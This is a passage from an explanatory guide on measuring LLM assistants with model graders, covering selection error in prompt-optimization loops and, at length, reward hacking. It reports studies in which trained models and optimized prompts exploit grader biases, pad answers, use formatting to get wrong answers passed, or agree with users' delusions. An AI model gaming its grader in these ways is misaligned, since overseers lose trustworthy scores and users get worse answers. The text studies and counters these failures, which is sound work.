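Suppose the manager fails a reply for apologising too much, and a colleague fails a similar one for being cold. If the grader's examples are chosen at random, its standard may depend on which ones it gets. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), newer feedback replaces older notes that contradict it. This makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but it lets whoever commented last set the policy when two people disagree. The shop should record who made each correction and when, and have the manager settle the conflict.

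As rules accumulate, it also gets harder to tell which one caused a bad decision. Liu and colleagues first blamed every rule that the facilitator cited in a losing decision. This method blamed 27 of 38 citations, while a model that assessed each rule separately on the same evidence blamed only five. Their loop removes rules that do more harm than good and rules that go unused for five rounds.

A grader corrected by only a few people also learns their blind spots and leniency. Buckley and colleagues' trained grader gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, possibly because the physicians it learned from had been lenient. MLflow recommends including several reviewers, but they need to apply the same standard. In the test with notebooks, the experts disagreed most about data exploration, and MemAlign didn't improve the data exploration grader.

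Corrections can also be wrong. In MemAlign, a wrong case affects only replies that resemble it, but a wrong rule goes into the prompt for every reply. Databricks warns that a system can learn the wrong lessons from low-quality records and that retrieval gets harder as the store grows.

Showing people the model's grade first can bias their corrections. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions, some with a model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people often took them, which significantly changed the labels. Models also scored higher when evaluated against the labels made with suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoids this bias by showing the model's answer only after the person has made an initial judgment. The support manager could grade each reply before seeing the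 grader's verdict.

Model graders are also susceptible to anchoring. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attached wrong labels to items that models were grading, which flipped 10.18% of their correct judgments. The shop should therefore remove any earlier grade from a reply before the grader sees it again.

### When corrected replies become test items

The shop's grader agrees with the manager on 88% of new replies. Suppose the shop measures this on a fixed set of 100 replies, and over several months some of them go into the store of cases with the manager's grades. When the grader gets one of these replies again, it finds the stored copy and repeats the manager's grade, which does not help it grade other replies.

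| Test replies in the store, of 100 | Agreement on stored replies | Agreement on the rest | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 88% | 88% |
| 30 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| 70 | 100% | 88% | 96% |
| 100 | 100% | – | 100% |

It looks as if the grader is steadily improving with feedback, but its agreement on new replies is still 88%.

The inflated figures also make the correction for grading errors less accurate. With the grader's real sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.8), the formula corrects a pass rate of 76% to 80%. If 70% of both the good and the bad test replies are in the store, the measured sensitivity and specificity rise to 0.97 and 0.94, and the formula gives (0.76 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.94 − 1), or about 77%. The shop would believe that its grader was nearly perfect and would underestimate its assistant's pass rate by about three percentage points.

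The shop should decide which replies can enter the store before the manager grades them. Removing exact copies may still leave similar replies to the same question, so all replies to a question and to reworded versions of it should stay on the same side of the split. Liu and colleagues similarly kept each group's three discussions together when they divided their data.

Netflix's weekly samples avoid the problem at first, because the team checks the grader on them before adding them to the training and validation data. But if an alert led to a new rubric, the team would need another sample to test it, since the rubric would have been tuned on the sample that raised the alert.

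Keeping some replies out of the store leaves fewer corrections for the grader to learn from. If the manager grades forty replies a week, the shop could use 25 for corrections and reserve 15 for testing. If the grader agrees with the manager 88% of the time, one week's 15 replies give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Ten weeks would give 150 replies and reduce the margin to about five points. The shop could test each new version of the grader on all 150, as long as nobody had used them to improve it.

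## Selection error: why the winning score overstates the gain

Even if the shop's grader made no mistakes, the assistant's score could still be too high. The shop keeps the best-scoring of several versions of the instructions, and the winning version's score is usually due partly to luck. This effect is called the winner's curse, and selection error is the amount by which it raises the winning version's score above its true pass rate.

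The correction for grading errors doesn't remove selection error. When the grader is perfect, its sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and the formula returns the score unchanged.

### Four equally good prompts

Suppose four prompts each produce a good reply 70% of the time, and the shop tests each on a separate set of 16 questions, so that their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16), or 11.5 percentage points. The highest of four independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.03 standard errors, so the best score is on average about 12 points too high. The winning prompt would therefore score about 82% on the test, while still giving customers a good reply 70% of the time.

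| Questions per prompt | Standard error | Average excess of the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 12 points |
| 64 | 5.7 points | 6 points |
| 256 | 2.9 points | 3 points |

Using four times as many test questions halves the amount by which the winning score overstates the gain. Going from 4 to 16 candidate prompts increases that amount by about 70%, because the multiplier rises from 1.03 to 1.77.

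Picking the top-scoring prompt does no harm in this example, because the prompts are equally good and only the reported score is wrong. It can do harm when most of the new prompts are worse than the current one, because a worse prompt can score highest by luck and replace it.

### What a measured gain contains

In most loops the candidates all answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. In each round, a model writes *K* new prompts, and the loop scores them on the same *n* questions as the current prompt. A candidate's measured gain is its pass rate minus the current prompt's, and it has three parts:

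measured gain = true gain + shared error + the candidate's own error

The shared error affects every candidate in the round equally. If the current prompt scored low by chance on these questions, every candidate's gain over it looks larger than it is. This can't change which candidate comes first, but it can make the winner seem to beat the current prompt when it doesn't.

A candidate's own error does affect which one comes first, so part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. The model therefore shrinks the lead towards the average:

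expected true lead = *h*² × measured lead, where *h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and *e* is the standard deviation of their own errors. If the candidates are almost equally good, *h*² is close to 0 and nearly all of the lead is luck. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ + *c*

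where σ = √(*s*² + *e*²), κ is the expected highest of *K* standard normal values (1.03 for four candidates), and *c* is the average shared error, which is zero on fresh questions.

Suppose *s* is 6 points and *e* is 8, so that σ is 10 and *h*² is 0.36. The best of four candidates then scores 10.3 points above the average candidate, but only 3.7 of those points are real, so the score overstates the gain by 6.6 points. If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the current prompt, the winner appears 5.3 points better than the current prompt but is actually 1.3 points worse.

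The formula describes the best candidate before the loop accepts or rejects it. A loop that keeps only candidates with a positive measured gain discards those with unlucky scores, which usually makes the overstatement larger among the candidates it keeps.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small Qwen models improved their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Code compared each answer with a known correct one, so no model grader could be misled. In each round, the Qwen model received four of its failures and wrote four new instructions. The loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions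 on 600 held-out items.

The loops started from a one-sentence prompt, such as "Classify the question." On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved on it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite made the model less accurate. Many rewrites that looked like improvements therefore scored higher only by chance.

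Before starting the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses. They then ran each loop for 20 rounds with eight random seeds. In the table, the excess is the final selection score minus accuracy on the held-out items.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
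| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items. On Banking77, the selection score of the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points, but the model did not become more accurate.

After an adjustment for keeping only apparent improvements, the formula predicted the average overstatement well for changes made in the first round. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1. The formula was much less accurate for single tasks. On Banking77, for example, it predicted 7.0 points and the actual average was 12.9, though this average covers only four changes.

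### Predictions that failed

Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC, as Hu and Tang had expected, but not to detectably better ones on GSM8K. In earlier trial runs, 16-item loops made the model worse on Banking77, but this did not happen again with new seeds.

Surprisingly, stricter rules for accepting a change, meant to keep the loop from adopting lucky candidates, showed no benefit. One rule used earlier runs to estimate how good proposals usually are and adopted a candidate only if its estimated true gain was positive. Another chose the winner on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, loops with these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below loops that kept whatever scored better, though neither difference is statistically clear. With a conventional significance test, the 7B model gained 1.8 points on TREC instead of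 14.0 because the loop hardly ever changed anything.

The first two rules had helped in a separate test of single decisions on fresh questions. What Hu and Tang call lock-in may explain the difference. The current instruction won partly through luck on these 16 items, and it keeps its inflated score as long as the loop reuses them. Later candidates have to beat that score, so the simple rule is already stricter than it looks. Consistent with this, later changes were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh items. The study doesn't isolate lock-in as the cause, but in one small comparison, drawing new items every round doubled the number of changes and lowered the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

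### The same error in two prompt optimizers

The main study used simple loops and old models, so Hu and Tang also tested two widely available optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches for the best one. In the table, the apparent gain is the improvement on the items the optimizer used to choose its final prompt.

| Optimizer and task | Apparent gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Apparent gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
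|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so selection error doesn't cast doubt on them. But a team shouldn't quote the score that the optimizer used for selection.

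A larger selection set reduced the overstatement in nearly every case, but it didn't always produce a better prompt. MIPROv2's real gain on TREC doubled with 256 items, while GEPA's stayed the same. GEPA had a fixed number of evaluations, so it could try many more candidates when it scored each one on only 16 items. A team might reasonably search with a small set, as long as it measures the final score on different items.

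The error remained large when GEPA started from a prompt it had already optimized. The 16-item score then showed a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Why a test set wears out

Selection error also builds up when a team keeps using scores on the same held-out set to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that each new attempt then depends on the held-out data, so the score is no longer an independent check.

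Scores alone can cause this, even if nobody looks at the questions. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate it in *The Ladder* with an attack on a machine learning competition's leaderboard. The contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined answers score well above 50% on the leaderboard's items but 50% on any others. With *k* submissions and *n* items, the inflation grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

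Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the published score can rise only a limited number of times, and the contestant learns little from each attempt. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the largest error grows no faster than about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), so extra submissions add far less error.

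Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a prompt's score on the training items with its score on the held-out items. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals only that the held-out score is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts this toward a fixed limit. When it reaches the limit, it stops returning scores.

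These guarantees are of little use for the small test sets in most evaluation loops. For 20 submissions on 50 questions, the Ladder's error bound is 39 points before multiplying by the constant in the proof. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires over a million held-out items to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The formula covers the worst case, and overfitting in ordinary use can be much smaller. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 submissions. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

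### PACE and SIREN

Two methods from 2026 are meant to control selection error in these loops. PACE is used to decide whether to adopt a change, and SIREN is used to estimate performance after the search ends.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The candidate and the current prompt answer the same questions, and the method skips every question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and halves it whenever only the current prompt is right. It adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, without raising the risk of adopting a candidate that is no better.

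In one experiment, small Qwen models edited their prompts when no real improvement was available. The usual rule of keeping any change that scored better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help. PACE accepted almost none. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposed changes, and PACE accepted only that change in every run.

PACE's drawback is that it misses smaller improvements. Even a candidate that never loses needs eight wins to reach 20 (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), which is hard to get from 16 questions. In Hu and Tang's trial runs, a variant of the test with 16 items accepted no candidates. This avoided a loss of 5.4 points on Banking77 but missed a gain of 15.8 points on TREC. Whether such caution helps depends on how often the proposed changes are improvements, which a team may not know in advance.

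The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still adopt five. It does not hold if the loop first uses the same questions to pick the best of several candidates, or reuses them from round to round.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN. After the search, the team freezes a shortlist of prompts and collects questions that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits these questions in half, using one half to weight the prompts by their scores and the other to measure how well they do. It repeats this with new splits and averages the results. It also calculates a margin of error that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

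Zhang and colleagues tried this with 11 models on university-level mathematics and law questions. On average, the top prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and optimizer. Not all of this gap is selection error, because the two figures describe different things. SIREN's standard weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, so SIREN's estimate is close to the average of the shortlist, while a team would normally deploy the best prompt. When the researchers compared each method with its own target on fresh data, both were off by about 0.2 points.

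SIREN suits a team that wants to know how well a tuning procedure works in general. The shop will put a single prompt on its website, so it can judge that prompt more directly by testing it on new questions.

### How many untouched questions?

The simplest remedy is to score the first and current versions on questions the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 loops with 16-item selection sets, where the real gain averaged 6.2 points.

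| Source of the estimated gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection set | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The selection set, with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 16 untouched items | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 untouched items | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 128 untouched items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and nearly removes the average error, but only because it corrects too much on some tasks and too little on others. Scoring on the 64 untouched items removes the bias on every task and takes about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. A single estimate is still off by about 6 points, as much as the average gain. That is accurate enough to show that a claimed gain of 25 points is really 2, but not to distinguish a gain of 4 from no gain at all.

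The number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions get different grades. If their grades differ on a share *v* of *m* questions, the 95% margin of error on the measured gain is roughly 1.96 × √(*v*/*m*).

| 95% margin | Questions needed if 10% of grades differ | If 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 40 | 80 |
| ±5 points | 150 | 310 |
| ±3 points | 430 | 850 |

The shop's 50 held-out questions would give a margin of error of about 12 points if two versions received different grades on a fifth of them. That is enough to detect a very large drop in the pass rate, but most single edits to a prompt change it by much less. The shop would do better to save the held-out questions for comparing the first version with the one it plans to launch, when many small gains may have added up, than to use them on every edit.

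A margin of 5 points would require about 310 questions, each answered by both versions. The support manager, who grades forty replies a week, would need more than 15 weeks to grade all 620. A model grader could finish the same day, but the result would include the grader's errors.

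## Overfitting to the grader

Overfitting to the grader means gains in the grader's score that come from its errors or omissions and not from better outputs. Researchers who train models usually call it reward hacking. It could happen even if the shop tested its assistant on 10,000 fresh questions. More questions reduce selection error because luck averages out, but they don't correct a consistent mistake by the grader. Suppose the grader accepts vague promises such as "I'm sure we can sort something out". An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring instructions will favour those that produce more of these promises, and the score will rise while customers get worse replies.

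Overfitting to the grader is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone optimizes the assistant, vague promises may be so rare that the grader's failure to detect them hardly affects the score, but the optimizer makes them common.

### Why more questions don't help

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

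score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies at random from reply to reply. Bias is whatever the grader consistently credits too much or too little. Suppose the shop compares two sets of instructions (the figures are invented):

| Instructions | True pass rate | Bias | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | +4 points | 74% |
| Y | 66% | +12 points | 78% |

X is better, but Y has the higher expected score, so a larger test makes the shop more likely to choose the wrong one. If the shop tests each on 16 separate questions, Y wins only about 60% of the time because of noise. With 1,000 questions each, Y wins about 98% of the time.

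The optimizer can exploit the grader only if the grader overrates some replies more than others and the assistant can produce more of the overrated ones. A bias that is the same for every reply wouldn't affect the optimizer's choice, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a learned grader and measured the typical pattern of overfitting. The grader's score kept rising, while an independent measure of quality rose and then fell. Two 2024 papers, by Alexander Pan and colleagues and by Jane Pan and colleagues, found that a model can also exploit a grader without being trained against it, by repeatedly revising its work in response to feedback.

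### A weak grader and a strong one

A grader can give credit for a criterion that the reply doesn't meet. For example, it might accept "The money can take 30 days to reach your account" as a statement of the 30-day limit. It can also apply every criterion correctly and still overrate the reply if the rubric omits something important, such as telling customers that goods must be unused. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems at the data company Scale AI.

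A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained to answer questions in medicine and science using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each question had its own rubric, and one model graded the answers during training. This grader was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a reference panel that was not used in training.

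Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
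| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with GPT-4o mini may have occurred partly because real progress was running out. Criteria that the model already meets reliably can't be newly credited, so mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new credits. But the panel's scores also diverged from the training grader's. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, halfway through, then slipped to 0.36 by the final step, while GPT-4o mini's score peaked only at or near the end.

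HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians, gave a similar result. The model trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and fell back to 27.7, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. (The paper describes the fall as 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores give 19%.)

Some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been right, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of expert-graded answers (a macro-F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). GPT-4o mini scored 76.3, four points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, but during training it gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected. Graders that perform similarly on ordinary answers can therefore differ widely in reliability when a model is trained against them.

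Models also sorted the 53,447 rejected credits by cause. In 33% of them, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. In 21%, the answer was merely on the right topic, and in 18% the grader had inferred a claim that the answer never made. These proportions were nearly the same for both graders. The errors on criteria with two requirements are a reason for the shop to split "the limit is 30 days and goods must be unused" into two criteria, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether splitting helps.

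### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

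| Without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to things it should get right or avoid. A longer answer has more chances to include the things it should contain. As answers met more of these criteria during training, they tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The answers seem to have become less accurate mainly because they made more claims.

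The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral, because its instructions were to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No doctors compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three panel members.

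The shop's rubric could have the same problem if it listed ten facts that a reply should mention. A criterion such as "contains nothing the customer didn't need" would counter this by penalizing unnecessary content.

### Biases planted on purpose

Real graders have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting and when it started. Wang and colleagues therefore planted a known bias. One grader scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

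The model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessings in health answers and at step 478 for self-praise in the instruction tasks. The model generally found a feature sooner if its good answers already tended to contain it. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 to 27.3 after learning to exploit one. On HealthBench, two of the three exploiting models still did slightly better than the original, though worse than the model trained without a bias.

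Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without seeing the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and narrows down when the change began. The best version was off by 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained a shortcut, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

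The shop can compare early and late replies by hand to find patterns that look harmless in any one reply. A closing line such as "I hope this complete and accurate answer helps" looks suspicious if none of the passing replies had it in the first round and half of them have it in the tenth.

### Self-play: more passes, no more right answers

In self-play, a model writes answers, grades them itself and trains on the grades. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. The grader had no answer key, but Zhou checked the answers against one that the loop never used. The model had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. Before self-play, the grader passed 72% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions. Afterwards it passed 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers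 instead, the pass rate didn't inflate.

The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, since the grader can wrongly pass only those. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after self-play was only 9 points. If 80% of the shop's replies are good, overfitting can inflate the score by at most 20 points, unless it also makes the replies worse.

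Inflation doesn't always occur, even when it is possible. With Gemma 3 12B in place of Qwen, it appeared in three of five runs. It can also happen when nobody is looking for it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned in training to use headings, bullet points and bold text, which led a GPT-4o grader to pass wrong answers. Only 6.7% of the answers the grader passed contained the reference answer.

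### From trained weights to rewritten prompts

Most of these results come from training a model's weights, whereas the shop only rewrites instructions. Wahi compares these two methods with a third, picking the best of several answers. All three favour outputs that the grader overrates, provided the system can produce them, so the shop faces the same basic problem, but the percentages and timing from training don't apply to it. Training makes many small adjustments, while a prompt optimizer makes a few large ones. A prompt can only bring out what the model can already do, but one added sentence can affect every reply.

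Limiting the length of edits does not guarantee safety. Wahi modelled a restricted, prompt-like adjustment in a calculation with five possible outputs and a starting true quality of 0.31. True quality rose to 0.60 when the grader overrated rare outputs, but fell to 0.04 when it overrated the most common output.

There is good evidence that exploitation doesn't require training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and let the same model choose among them. The grader's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate with one program per problem and 59 points above it with 16 to choose from, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. *COBALT* (2026) also found considerable exploitation when recent models revised their code in response to incorrect test cases.

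The most direct evidence about prompt optimizers comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring:

- Half of the multiple-choice questions hinted at a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint.
- Simulated users asked whether delusional ideas were true, and the score rewarded agreement if the user trusted AI.
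- The grader of a word puzzle also read the model's criticism of its own solution, so leaving out the criticism raised the score.

The optimized prompts generally increased exploitation and lowered true performance, but they usually also described the exploit in plain words. When another model deleted those lines, exploitation fell and true performance improved. This is an advantage of changing only the prompt, because a team can't read trained weights in the same way.

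However, most of the runs explicitly told the optimizer to look for exploits, because the models proposing the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting them. The model that deleted the lines also had information about which exploit to look for. The experiments show that an optimized prompt can contain an exploit and that people can usually find it by reading the prompt, but they don't measure how often an optimizer without that instruction would write one.

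Overfitting to the grader happens in ordinary loops. The facilitator's rule about speaking after every fixed number of turns is one case, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that filled a prompt with keywords the grader rewarded. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, also names overfitting to a single grader as a reason optimized prompts transfer poorly to other models and subjects.

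### Stronger graders, and graders that answer first

In the Scale AI study, a stronger training grader reduced the loss of overall quality on the seven-point scale from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A stronger grader alone helped much less against the wrong answers from self-play, and the larger Qwen3-14B still accepted 77% of them.

When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer it was grading, it still passed 72% of wrong answers. It passed only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was grading. Zhou trained a model with rewards from a grader that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and this grader passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The model didn't become more accurate, but its score no longer rose when its accuracy did not.

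The method requires a grader that can solve the problem itself, and it made the smallest grader worse at choosing programs. It also requires answers that can be compared exactly, and refund replies can't be compared that way. The shop could still have its grader write down what the policy allows ("exchange, no refund") before it reads the reply. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work, so the shop would have to test this on labelled replies.

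### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy that changes neither the grader nor the rubric. At each training step, a random 30% or 50% of the criteria are left out of the score. If a model learns to open every answer with a tidy summary because this satisfies "well organized", the summary earns nothing on the steps that leave out that criterion.

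GPT-4o mini was the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided an independent score on other sets of questions. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Subject and share of criteria dropped | Best independent score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score still fell by 16 points, compared with 22 without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a much better science model (67.5) than continuing to train with dropout (57.4). Dropping 60% of the criteria made medical scores late in training slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from a single run.

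The training grader's score doesn't show when the peak has been reached, so stopping there requires another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. It suits teams that train a model's weights, which a prompt optimizer leaves unchanged.

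If two criteria overlap, dropping each at random half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. But dropout cannot penalise a fault that the rubric omits. It could also do damage in a prompt loop, where they did not test it. If one round left out "promises nothing that policy forbids", the loop could select instructions that encourage such promises, so the shop would need to keep that criterion in every round.

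### Rubrics that change

A team can also repair the rubric by adding criteria during training, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* does, or by looking for weaknesses before it starts. The RubricArmor method, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. One example correctly names Paris as the capital of France, then places it in Asia. If a quality check confirms the fault, the model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

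RubricArmor's finished rubrics chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine tests, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best alternative method. The figure was 72.8% when the model wrote sample answers without trying to fool the rubric, so the attempts to fool it accounted for much of the gain. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

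One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the attacking, quality checking and repairing, so the rubric won't cover any fault that the model doesn't recognise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists further risks for rubrics that keep changing while the system trains on them, including feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the grader.

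### A second grader that the optimizer never sees

In the dropout study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers every 20 steps without affecting the training. It cost about 20 times as much as the training grader, so it was too expensive to use on every answer. These occasional checks were enough to show that the medical model had peaked around step 240 of 600.

A team should compare the changes in the two graders' scores rather than the scores themselves, since one grader may be stricter. Suppose new instructions raise the shop's pass rate from 65% to 80% with the usual grader, but only from 58% to 60% with the second. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score rose by 15 points and the other by two. If each grader gives different grades to the old and new replies on a fifth of the 200 questions, each change has a margin of error of about six points, so luck is also unlikely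 to explain the gap.

Held-out questions are still needed alongside the second grader. As Wahi explains, new questions can expose instructions that fit only the old ones, but the same grader will make the same mistakes on them. A second grader can expose tricks that work only on the first.

Some tricks that fool the grader used in training also fool other graders. After Qwen3-4B was trained against its own grades, Gemma 3 12B accepted 92% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, up from 76%, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57%, up from only 48%. Zhou then trained the model against three graders from different families, all of which had to accept an answer. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

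A second grader with the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the long medical answers until it judged them without the rubric. The shop could therefore give its second grader the policy, the question and the reply, but no criteria, and ask whether the reply would serve the customer well.

If the shop starts choosing instructions by the second grader's score, it will be optimizing for that grader too. It is safer to use the second grader rarely and have a person settle disagreements between the two. In the example, the usual grader passes 160 of the 200 new replies and the second grader passes 120, so at least 40 replies pass the usual grader but fail the second. That is about as many as the support manager reads in a week.

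## Code checks and model graders: which should have the last word

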